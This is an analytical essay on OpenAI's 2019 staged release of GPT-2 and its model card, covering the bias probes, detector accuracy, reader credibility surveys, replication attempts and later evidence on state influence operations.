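# OpenAI's GPT-2 model card and the 2019 debate over staged release

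## GPT-2, its release in four stages, and what a model card is

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced it in February 2019. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes but at first published only the smallest, saying that people might use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the other three over the next nine months. The delay set off a dispute among researchers about what a laboratory should publish, and when. In August, when OpenAI released the third size, it also added a model card, a short document kept beside the code on GitHub that describes the model's intended uses, its limits and how OpenAI tested it.

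### The model

Given the beginning of a text, GPT-2 computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The probability of a whole passage $x$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the product of these step-by-step predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A predictor can use the same formula to write. It draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. GPT-2 could take up to 1,024 tokens into account at a time. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

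*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that came with the announcement, describes how Radford, Wu and colleagues built the training dataset, WebText. They wanted varied but readable text, and general scrapes of the web contained too much gibberish, so they used Reddit users' votes to select pages. They collected every outside link that had earned at least three "karma" (roughly, net approving votes) on the site, 45 million in all, and extracted the text. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the data, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 gigabytes of text, with no link later than December 2017. They also removed Wikipedia, because many standard tests draw on it and the model would otherwise have seen some of the answers.

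The paper is mostly about tasks GPT-2 had not been trained to do. The model set new records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without being trained on them. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when that word makes sense only in the wider context. GPT-2 reached 63% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 59% and more than 95% for people. Its translations and summaries were far worse than those of specialised systems.

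The argument over release depended on how well GPT-2 could write. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced the model, GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had hand-picked the samples in the post, so they were somewhat better than the model's average output. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, gave more control over what the model wrote. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

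GPT-2's abilities are no longer impressive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A review of that work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a length of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Later models have gone well beyond that. GPT-2 has also become much cheaper to build. In a calculation reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's original training run took a week and cost about $43,000, while he could train a model with a better score in three hours for about $73. A hobbyist can now rebuild GPT-2 in an afternoon, which is relevant to judging the fears of 2019 but doesn't settle whether they were reasonable at the time.

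### The four releases

| Date (2019) | Parameters | First reported as | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 345M | Samples from all four models; part of WebText; a baseline detector |
| August | 774M | 762M | Report on the release; model-sharing agreement; model card |
| November | 1.5B (1,558M) | 1,542M | Improved detector; revised report and model card |

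OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first and later put a correction on the front page of its code repository, *gpt-2* (2019). In writing from that year, "117M" and "124M" therefore refer to the same model.

In February OpenAI withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger models' weights, which are the parameters a model learns in training. The weights matter most for misuse because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. A laboratory can release more weights later but can't recall those it has already released.

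In May, OpenAI published samples from all four models, which let outsiders study the 1.5B model's writing, or train a detector (a program that classifies a text as written by a person or by a model), six months before they could run the model itself. For each model, it released 250,000 texts sampled from the model's full probability distribution and another 250,000 sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which tends to give tidier prose. It also released 250,000 documents from the part of WebText it had kept out of training. In November, OpenAI added a stronger detector of its own, which identified about 95% of the 1.5B model's output. The full WebText dataset stayed private, and Microsoft's catalogue page for *gpt2-medium* still describes it as unreleased.

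### OpenAI's reasons

The February post listed uses that OpenAI hoped for, including writing assistants and better translation, and four that it feared. People might use such models to generate misleading news articles, to impersonate others online, to automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and to automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People already did these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program that writes passable text on request would make them all cheaper, disinformation campaigns in particular.

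OpenAI introduced the list as things it could "imagine", and reported no case of anyone having used a language model in these ways. Its own later account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), concedes that OpenAI was unsure how best to characterise the risk of disinformation when it first raised it.

OpenAI was also tentative about the decision itself. It called both the withholding and its public discussion of it "an experiment", and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It argued that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated what to publish when a result has an obvious harmful use, and that AI would eventually need publication norms too, or shared expectations about what researchers publish, when and to whom. It also quoted its 2018 Charter, which had predicted that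 safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. On this reasoning, withholding GPT-2 could be worthwhile as practice for a more dangerous later model, even if GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous itself.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them openly. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. By OpenAI's own account, then, withholding the model could delay the spread of the capability by months but not prevent it. A fair assessment of the decision has to consider what people did with that time and whether the risk was large enough to justify the delay.

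It is easy to read the four-step plan back into February, and OpenAI's later report rather encourages this. But the original post contains no schedule for the larger models, only a promise to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. The term "staged release" arrived with an update in May. OpenAI defined it there as the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could assess the models' properties, discuss their consequences for society and evaluate the effects after each step. In the same update it listed what it had weighed before publishing the second model:

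- how easily various users could get coherent text out of models of different sizes
- how much of the work a human still had to do
- how likely, and how soon, others were to replicate and publish the model
- evidence of actual use, together with experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as the generator of Amazon reviews
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
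- the views of experts and other interested parties

OpenAI concluded that the second model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest and a substantially lower one than the largest, and that many groups could already train something like it. Other groups' ability to replicate the model seems to have mattered a good deal, because OpenAI wrote that the "evolving replication landscape" had informed its judgement of what was appropriate to release. OpenAI listed the factors it considered without giving weights or thresholds, and said it was still uncertain about some of them, so an outsider could not have used the list to predict its next decision.

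In August OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version changed its mind. By November other groups had released larger language models, which removed much of the reason to withhold the full GPT-2. OpenAI said it kept to the sequence anyway to give the community a test case of a complete staged release.

### Sharing the model with partners

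The May update paired staged release with a second mechanism, partnership-based sharing, in which OpenAI gave chosen outside researchers access to models it had not published. Four institutions took part:

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.
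- The University of Oregon developed bias probes, prompts that researchers give to a model many times to see which associations its outputs show.
- The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another.

Some partners received the model under a non-commercial agreement, some drew samples from it through a secure interface, and some may have done both. According to a summary of the agreement published by Solaiman and colleagues, a partner could use the model only for internal research, and only for purposes specified in its own copy. It could not pass the model to anyone else, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission. It had to update OpenAI on its progress every four weeks and submit a written report at the end.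 OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited.

The clause on publishing matters most for anyone relying on the partners' findings. A partner had to send OpenAI its manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The obvious argument for this rule is that a paper on how extremists might fine-tune a model could also serve as instructions. But the rule gave OpenAI a narrow veto over research into the risks of its own product, and the published summary mentions no outside party who could decide whether a safety objection was genuine. Nothing in these documents suggests that OpenAI ever used the veto.

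### Model cards

The partners had contracts with OpenAI, but most people who used GPT-2 downloaded it. For them, OpenAI adopted the model card, a format that researchers mainly at Google had proposed the previous autumn. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that every released machine-learning model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its performance under various conditions and its known weaknesses. The paper compared this record to the datasheets that accompany electronic components, and took the idea of listing unsuitable uses from the warning labels on food and toys.

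"Model Cards for Model Reporting" focuses on errors that affect some people more than others and that an average hides. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after companies had put the systems to use. The paper's central demand is therefore "disaggregated evaluation", which means reporting results by group and by combinations of groups, such as age together with gender. Its model card template has nine sections.

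| Section | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, where to send questions |
| Intended use | Main uses and users the developer had in mind; uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, their uncertainty |
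| Evaluation data | The datasets used for testing, and why |
| Training data | The same for training where possible; otherwise at least basic facts about its make-up |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who would bear them, steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, gaps in the testing, advice to users |

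"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lets developers adapt the list and works through two examples, both classifiers. One detects smiles in photographs, and when it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The other scores the toxicity of online comments. Its first version did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. In both cases each item has a right answer, so anyone can count the errors for each group. There is usually no single right way to continue an arbitrary text, so it is not obvious what the table of results should contain for a program that does this. Mitchell and colleagues thought their framework could document any trained model, but they gave no example of a text generator.

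"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges the more general weakness that a card is only as accurate as its writer is honest. It considers it unlikely that the format could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading cards, and it recommends third-party audits as well. The card is meant to come after the decision to release, once a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under this scheme, the review decides whether to publish a model at all, and the card then informs the people who will use it. OpenAI's review was the staged release, with its partners and its list of factors.

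OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) opens by naming the paper by Mitchell and colleagues as its inspiration. The first of its two versions is dated August 2019, the month OpenAI released the 774M model. The second is dated November 2019, when OpenAI revised the card to cover the full model.

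## What the GPT-2 model card says and the tests behind it

The card is a page or two long and follows the order of the template by Mitchell and colleagues, but omits several of its sections. OpenAI begins with the model details, where it says that its researchers developed GPT-2 and that the training data stop at the end of 2017. This section also links to the February blog post and the technical paper.

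Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, a download page for the 355M model, reproduces the part of the card on intended uses. OpenAI names "AI researchers and practitioners" as the primary users and imagines them studying the behaviour, capabilities, biases and constraints of large language models. It also lists secondary uses it thought likely: writing assistance (grammar help, or autocompletion of prose and code), creative writing and art, and entertainment such as games and chatbots. People were already doing most of this by November 2019. Solaiman and colleagues mention the code-completion tool Deep TabNine, a paper on grammar correction from Grammarly, and several poetry generators and chatbots.

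OpenAI also put two kinds of use out of scope. One is any use that requires the generated text to be true, because models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Taken literally, this excludes most practical writing. Solaiman and colleagues still count a medical question-answering system among GPT-2's beneficial applications, though they note in a footnote that its author meant it only as a proof of concept.

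In the other statement, on bias, OpenAI does not recommend putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployers first study the biases relevant to their use. This condition applies to chatbots, which OpenAI itself called a likely use. The card does not explain what an adequate study would involve. In effect, OpenAI left the testing to deployers, many of whom would have had less money and expertise for it than OpenAI.

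After covering uses, the model card describes WebText under the heading "Evaluation Data", although WebText was mainly used to train the model. The sites that contributed most were, in order, Google, Archive.org, Blogspot, GitHub and the New York Times. OpenAI published the names of the top 1,000 sites, which gives outsiders some idea of a dataset they cannot download in full.

At the end of the card, OpenAI writes that it is hard to know what "disciplined testing procedures" could fully reveal GPT-2's capabilities, or how the training data influence its outputs. It asks other researchers to investigate these questions and share their results. It also says that nobody yet knows whether people will be able to detect text from such models in the long run.

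OpenAI did not list in the card any of the malicious uses it had feared in February. It referred to them only in the caveat about detection, which mentions "our discussion of issues relating to potential misuse of the model". Someone who read only the card would not learn what those uses were, or that OpenAI had held back the larger models because of them. The omission is strange in a document about the model's risks, even if the blog post was one click away.

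### What changed in November

OpenAI left most of the text alone when it revised the card.

| Entry | August 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Model date | Spring 2019 | February 2019 |
| Model version | No entry | 1.5B, "the fourth and largest"; lists the other three sizes |
| Biases | Deployers should study them first | Adds that bias probes found no statistically significant difference between 774M and 1.5B |
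| Detection | Long-term prospects unclear | Adds a detector with about 95% accuracy and advice to combine several methods |

The card's only test results are in the additions on bias and detection. The August version had none.

### Measured against the template

OpenAI covered five of the nine sections in the template by Mitchell and colleagues, if its description of WebText counts for both training and evaluation data. It left out factors, metrics, quantitative analyses and ethical considerations. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot estimate a harm still note that they considered it and that it remains unknown. OpenAI could have done this for disinformation in a sentence or two.

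Some of the material missing from the card is on the front page of the same repository. OpenAI gives the licence and citation details there, warns that GPT-2's worst-case behaviour is not well understood, and recommends labelling generated text as synthetic before distributing it widely. The labelling advice bears directly on misuse and would have fitted easily into the card.

The lack of numbers is harder to excuse. The only performance figure in the November card, 95%, is for the detector, a different model. OpenAI's technical paper had plenty of results for GPT-2 itself, and Hugging Face later copied some onto its own pages. For example, the 355M model scores about 55% on LAMBADA and the largest version scores 63%, which a developer choosing between the two would want to know.

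OpenAI's caveat about testing procedures is a partial defence, because no standard test of a text generator's biases existed in 2019. But Mitchell and colleagues had suggested computing a score even for systems that don't output one, and comparing it across groups. Their examples were translation quality by demographic group and the error rates of speech recognisers. GPT-2 assigns a probability to any text, so OpenAI could have compared how well it predicted the writing of different groups, such as speakers of different dialects. This would not have captured every kind of bias, but the card could have included a table of the results.

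### The bias probes

Solaiman and colleagues describe the tests behind the new sentence on bias. They gave the model an opening phrase, collected at least 100 continuations, and sorted each one into a category by hand. For gender, the categories were male, female and genderless. They tested both the 774M and 1.5B models this way.

| Opening | What the model tended to write |
|---|---|
| "The criminal" | A man |
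| "The victim" | A man slightly more often than a woman; men were more often shot, beaten or stabbed, while women more often suffered sexual misconduct or domestic abuse |
| "Police describe the suspect as" | "White" or "black", more than any other description |
| "God is" | Christian text; otherwise often philosophers such as Nietzsche, and sometimes video games |
| "Every day I eat two bananas", in Bangla | English, or a mixture of English and another script; the Bangla was mostly gibberish |

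Solaiman and colleagues suggest that some of these patterns reflect the world, or at least the news. Men made up 73% of arrests in the United States in 2017, and Black people made up 27% of arrests and 13% of the population. These figures help explain the skews, but Solaiman and colleagues do not say how far an output would have to depart from them, or from an even split, to count as biased. They also acknowledge that a different word, such as "lawbreaker" in place of "suspect", might change the result. I think the choice of word probably matters a good deal. Police appeals in newspapers routinely give a suspect's skin colour, so the probe may mostly measure how crime reporters write.

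The probes are more useful as demonstrations that GPT-2 has biases than as a comparison between its versions. In the card, OpenAI used them for the comparison. It reported no statistically significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models on gender, race or religion, "implying" that people should approach all versions with similar caution. With 100 outputs from each model and a true share near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

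$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points. Suppose the smaller model made the victim a man in 50% of its outputs and the larger one in 60%. A test of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The margin is narrower for lopsided results, at about 8 points for a share near 90%, and it shrinks with more outputs. To bring it down to 5 points at an even split, OpenAI would have needed roughly 770 outputs from each model. The card gives neither the number of outputs nor a confidence interval, so its readers could not have worked this out.

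The inference has other gaps. The model card's sentence covers "all versions of GPT-2", but the comparison included only two of the four. The sentence also omits language, the one category in which Solaiman and colleagues found a change. Given the Bangla sentence, the 1.5B model produced Bangla and related languages more frequently, though often as strings of characters that formed no words.

The advice is still sound. Both models showed marked skews, which is reason enough to be careful with either, whether or not the skews are equal. But the probes can't support the stronger claim that the larger model is no more biased than the smaller. When OpenAI released the full model, it said the probes were "not comprehensive", which would have been worth repeating in the card.

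### Detecting GPT-2's text

The baseline detector that OpenAI published in May 2019 is a simple classifier. It counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text, gives less weight to those that are common across texts, and learns which ones suggest a human or machine author. OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of WebText documents and GPT-2 samples, so guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI researchers Clark, Radford and Wu reported its accuracy for each model and for two ways of generating text.

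| Model | Sampling from all tokens | Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
| 355M | 89% | 95% |
| 774M | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5B | 74% | 93% |

Text from larger models was generally harder for automated detectors to identify. Restricting the model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step made its text easier to detect, because it then used too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. But Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which human raters found such text harder to identify than text from looser sampling.

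The classifier did worse in conditions closer to real use. Its accuracy was about 15% lower on passages of 500 characters. When Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on Amazon reviews, detection fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of that drop occurred because the reviews were shorter than WebText documents.

They also tried using GPT-2 to detect its own output by checking the probability it assigned to a text, but this worked less well than counting words. Text sampled from all tokens was less probable than human writing, while text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens was more probable. A detector that flags improbable text will therefore miss the second kind.

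The card's 95% figure comes from the November detector. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, to tell GPT-2's output from WebText. Solaiman and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 samples of each, all 510 tokens long. Accuracy rose with text length and passed 90% at around 70 English words.

The result depended heavily on the training examples. Detectors trained only on text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens scored about 99% on more of the same, but about 50%, which is chance, on text sampled from all tokens. Training on nucleus samples worked best. In nucleus sampling, the model chooses from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the 1.5B model scored between 94% and 97% on all three kinds of text. The 95% figure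 is therefore a fair summary for long passages from unmodified GPT-2, but it is little guide to how well detection works when someone has altered the model to avoid it.

Even a reliable 95% would be too low for most purposes, because synthetic text may be rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector makes the wrong call on 5% of each kind. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic texts. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. The share of flagged texts that are really synthetic is

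$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

so about five in six of the flagged writers have done nothing wrong. In OpenAI's test half the texts were synthetic, and with that mixture the same detector would be right about 95% of its flags. With error rates of 0.1%, the website would wrongly flag about 10 people, and 91% of its flags would be correct. At 0.01% the figure is 99%.

This arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate across many kinds of generated text. In November OpenAI accordingly said that 95% was not enough for a detector to work alone. The card recommends combining automated detection with human judgement and with metadata, such as how quickly someone wrote a message or how many accounts share an internet address. It makes 95% look better than it is by leaving out the 99.9% standard.

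### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors have become very good at identifying ordinary AI text, although OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, and current models are far more capable than GPT-2. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors on 1,992 passages that included news, blogs, reviews and novels. One commercial product, Pangram, made almost no errors and was the only detector tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human texts without losing its ability to catch synthetic ones. That limit is strict by the standards of 2019, but a detector that only just met it would still wrongly flag about 50 people in the example above, or a third of everyone it flagged.

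The ranking of the commercial products is disputed. GPTZero (2026), which sells a competing detector, objected that the researchers had read the wrong field of its software's output. It reran the test and placed itself ahead of Pangram. A company's test of its own product isn't strong evidence, but the technical complaint could still be right.

Open-source detectors in the study by Jabarian and Imas labelled up to 78% of human text as AI-generated. OpenAI's 2019 detector can still be downloaded, but Hugging Face's *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector* carries a strong warning against using the detector to accuse students of submitting ChatGPT text, because it was trained to recognise only GPT-2 text.

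Even the best detectors can still be evaded. Epoch AI's *AI detectors false negatives* (2026) describes a test in which language models saw samples of 99 authors' work and imitated their styles. Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 10.8%. Counting "mixed" verdicts as successful detections lowers these rates to 6.1% and 8.8%. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the same detectors caught text from simple prompts almost every time and had the most trouble with scientific writing. This kind of imitation needs only a few sample passages and no fine-tuning, so it is much easier than the method that evaded OpenAI's first classifier in the Amazon-review experiment.

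## The case for and against withholding GPT-2, and the evidence

OpenAI's best argument for caution was that a release can't be undone, so a lab that is unsure of the risk should wait, learn more about it and publish later. The objections came from other researchers, who bore most of the burden of waiting.

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He wrote that they thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of withholding it for publicity. The technology news site The Next Web collected some of the complaints. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.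 Matt Gardner, a language researcher, objected that OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time), while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

Embargoes are routine, and nobody outside OpenAI could know its motives. Gardner's point about access is stronger, because the people best qualified to check OpenAI's claims couldn't do so. Few headlines distinguished between GPT-2 being known to be dangerous and OpenAI not being sure it was safe, though OpenAI's representatives later said they had meant journalists to understand only the second.

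Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, opposed withholding the model. She told the technology site VentureBeat that doing so would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups, who could reproduce the model from OpenAI's paper.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine *The Gradient*, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy is more useful for destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, than for deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, so governments have to restrict the materials and the know-how. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people then realised that anyone could alter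 a photograph. After Photoshop gave schoolchildren the same ability, people learned to trust photographs less. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to release the model, although he conceded that a short delay might be wise if OpenAI committed to a date, which it had not done in its February announcement.

Zhang's theory fits some of OpenAI's fears better than others. A forged news story may fail if its readers suspect forgery, but a thousand abusive comments can make a discussion impossible to follow even if everyone knows that a machine wrote them. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also questioned the Photoshop comparison. If public awareness is the remedy, the headlines that annoyed Gardner helped, because a very large audience learned from them that machines could now write plausible news.

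Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, made a different case for release. His team had built Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 that writes fake news articles, and found that it was also very good at detecting them. If the best generator is also the best detector, withholding it makes fake articles harder to catch.

### Was GPT-2 dangerous enough to withhold?

In 2019 researchers had no real propaganda campaign run with a language model to study. The best evidence on whether GPT-2 could fool readers came from surveys by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, which Solaiman and colleagues published in their report. For an early survey, Kreps and McCain selected GPT-2's most readable continuations of a *New York Times* article. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the 774M and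 1.5B models, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article.

A propagandist working at scale would not read every output, so the follow-up survey dropped the hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray advertisements and similar debris. For each model, 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings, which gives a number between 3 and 12, and rescaled the sum to an index from 1 to 10. The simplest way to do this is to subtract two:

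$$\text{credibility} = \text{believable} + \text{accurate} + \text{clear} - 2$$

On that reading, the averages convert back into ratings per question as follows.

| Model | Mean credibility (1–10) | Equivalent average rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 355M model did significantly worse than the 774M and 1.5B models. The gap between those two, about 0.06 of a point per question, was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote in November that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

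The result supports that decision less than it appears to. Kreps and McCain presumed that the gap would become significant with more respondents. Nineteen readers also gave the largest model's stories full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. The models wrote every story from the same sentence about North Korea, so the survey can't show how they compare on other topics, such as vaccines or a local election. Another problem is that OpenAI compared the 1.5B model with one it had already published. A developer that always judges a new model against its last release may never see an increase large enough to make it stop, even if the increases add up to a large one.

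The readers' comments are more worrying than the averages. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none thought that a machine had written the story. One noticed that a story generated by the 355M model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained the mistakes away. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy. By then anyone could download the 355M and 774M models.

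Still, a propagandist needs text that pushes a particular message, so a credible story about a cargo ship may not be useful. Zhang argued that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly. But he had first judged GPT-2's raw output from the wrong set of samples, and he acknowledged in a correction that the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories.

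Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) to test whether they could keep its output consistent with each. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly stayed consistent, though they occasionally produced text that argued against the ideology they were trained on. The researchers measured word choice and topic, so their results show that the text resembled propaganda, but not whether it would recruit anyone. They planned to survey experts and laypeople on how convincing the text was, but had not yet done so when OpenAI released the full model.

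OpenAI also watched for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers:

- people with little skill and few resources, some of them merely curious
- people with moderate programming ability who could build a tool, such as a spam generator
- "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups, often backed by states, with long-term aims

OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mainly for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry them out. The people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI attributed their interest to media coverage of its February announcement, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The publicity around withholding the model therefore seems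 to have caused some of the interest in misusing it.

OpenAI could learn a fair amount about the lower two tiers from this monitoring, but almost nothing about the third, because state-backed groups don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI's November finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is accurate but applies mainly to the people least able to do harm.

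Much better evidence on how state-linked operators use language models now suggests that the supply of text was not their main constraint. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Those employees, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Its batches of AI-written social media comments, which are close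 to what OpenAI had feared in 2019, attracted few likes or replies.

OpenAI thought that both campaigns closely resembled operations from before the AI age, and that AI had made some of the work easier. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier.

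OpenAI can only detect people who use its own products, so these reports would not include a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Even so, the cases they describe are evidence against the fears of 2019. These operators had a far better model than GPT-2, and they still depended on front organisations, false identities and editors willing to take their articles. GPT-2 would have been of little use to them, because its stories became incoherent within a few paragraphs.

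### Could withholding work?

OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would buy time. The first public challenge came in early June 2019 from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he announced that he had trained a model of the same size. Google had provided the computing power free through a research programme, and he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. A week later, after discussions with other researchers, he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep it private.

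With OpenAI's help, he had also found out that his model was much worse than GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = p(x)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. In his *Addendum*, Leahy judged his model less dangerous as a text generator than even the smallest GPT-2, and blamed his training setup, which he thought would be easy to fix. He still withheld the model, partly because others might use it as a shortcut to a better one and partly because publishing it would have undercut his argument for restraint.

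Leahy's attempt suggests that for a few months the obstacle was know-how more than hardware. But in August two master's students at Brown University, who had no previous experience with language models, published a 1.5B model that performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again provided. OpenAI had kept its own training code private, but the students were able to adapt the code that Zellers's team had released with Grover, changing few of its settings.

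The Brown team published because they reasoned that if two students could do this, many other people could too, and that language models were the best tool available for detecting text written by other language models. They had tried several times to get technical details from GPT-2's developers but failed. Meanwhile, Solaiman and colleagues complained that OpenAI had largely been unable to learn how replication efforts elsewhere were going.

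The delay therefore gave OpenAI and its partners about six months before an equivalent model was public. They did much of the research on credibility, detection and bias in that time, which was a real benefit. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that the general public would become a little more sceptical of what it read, but they report no measurement of this. The last three months of the delay, from August to November, are harder to justify as protection, because anyone could already download Brown's 1.5B model.

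Anandkumar's prediction about whom withholding the model would hurt holds up fairly well. Both replications depended on donated computing, so researchers without it had to wait. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect attackers of low and middling ability, who, according to their monitoring, were doing little more than discussing misuse.

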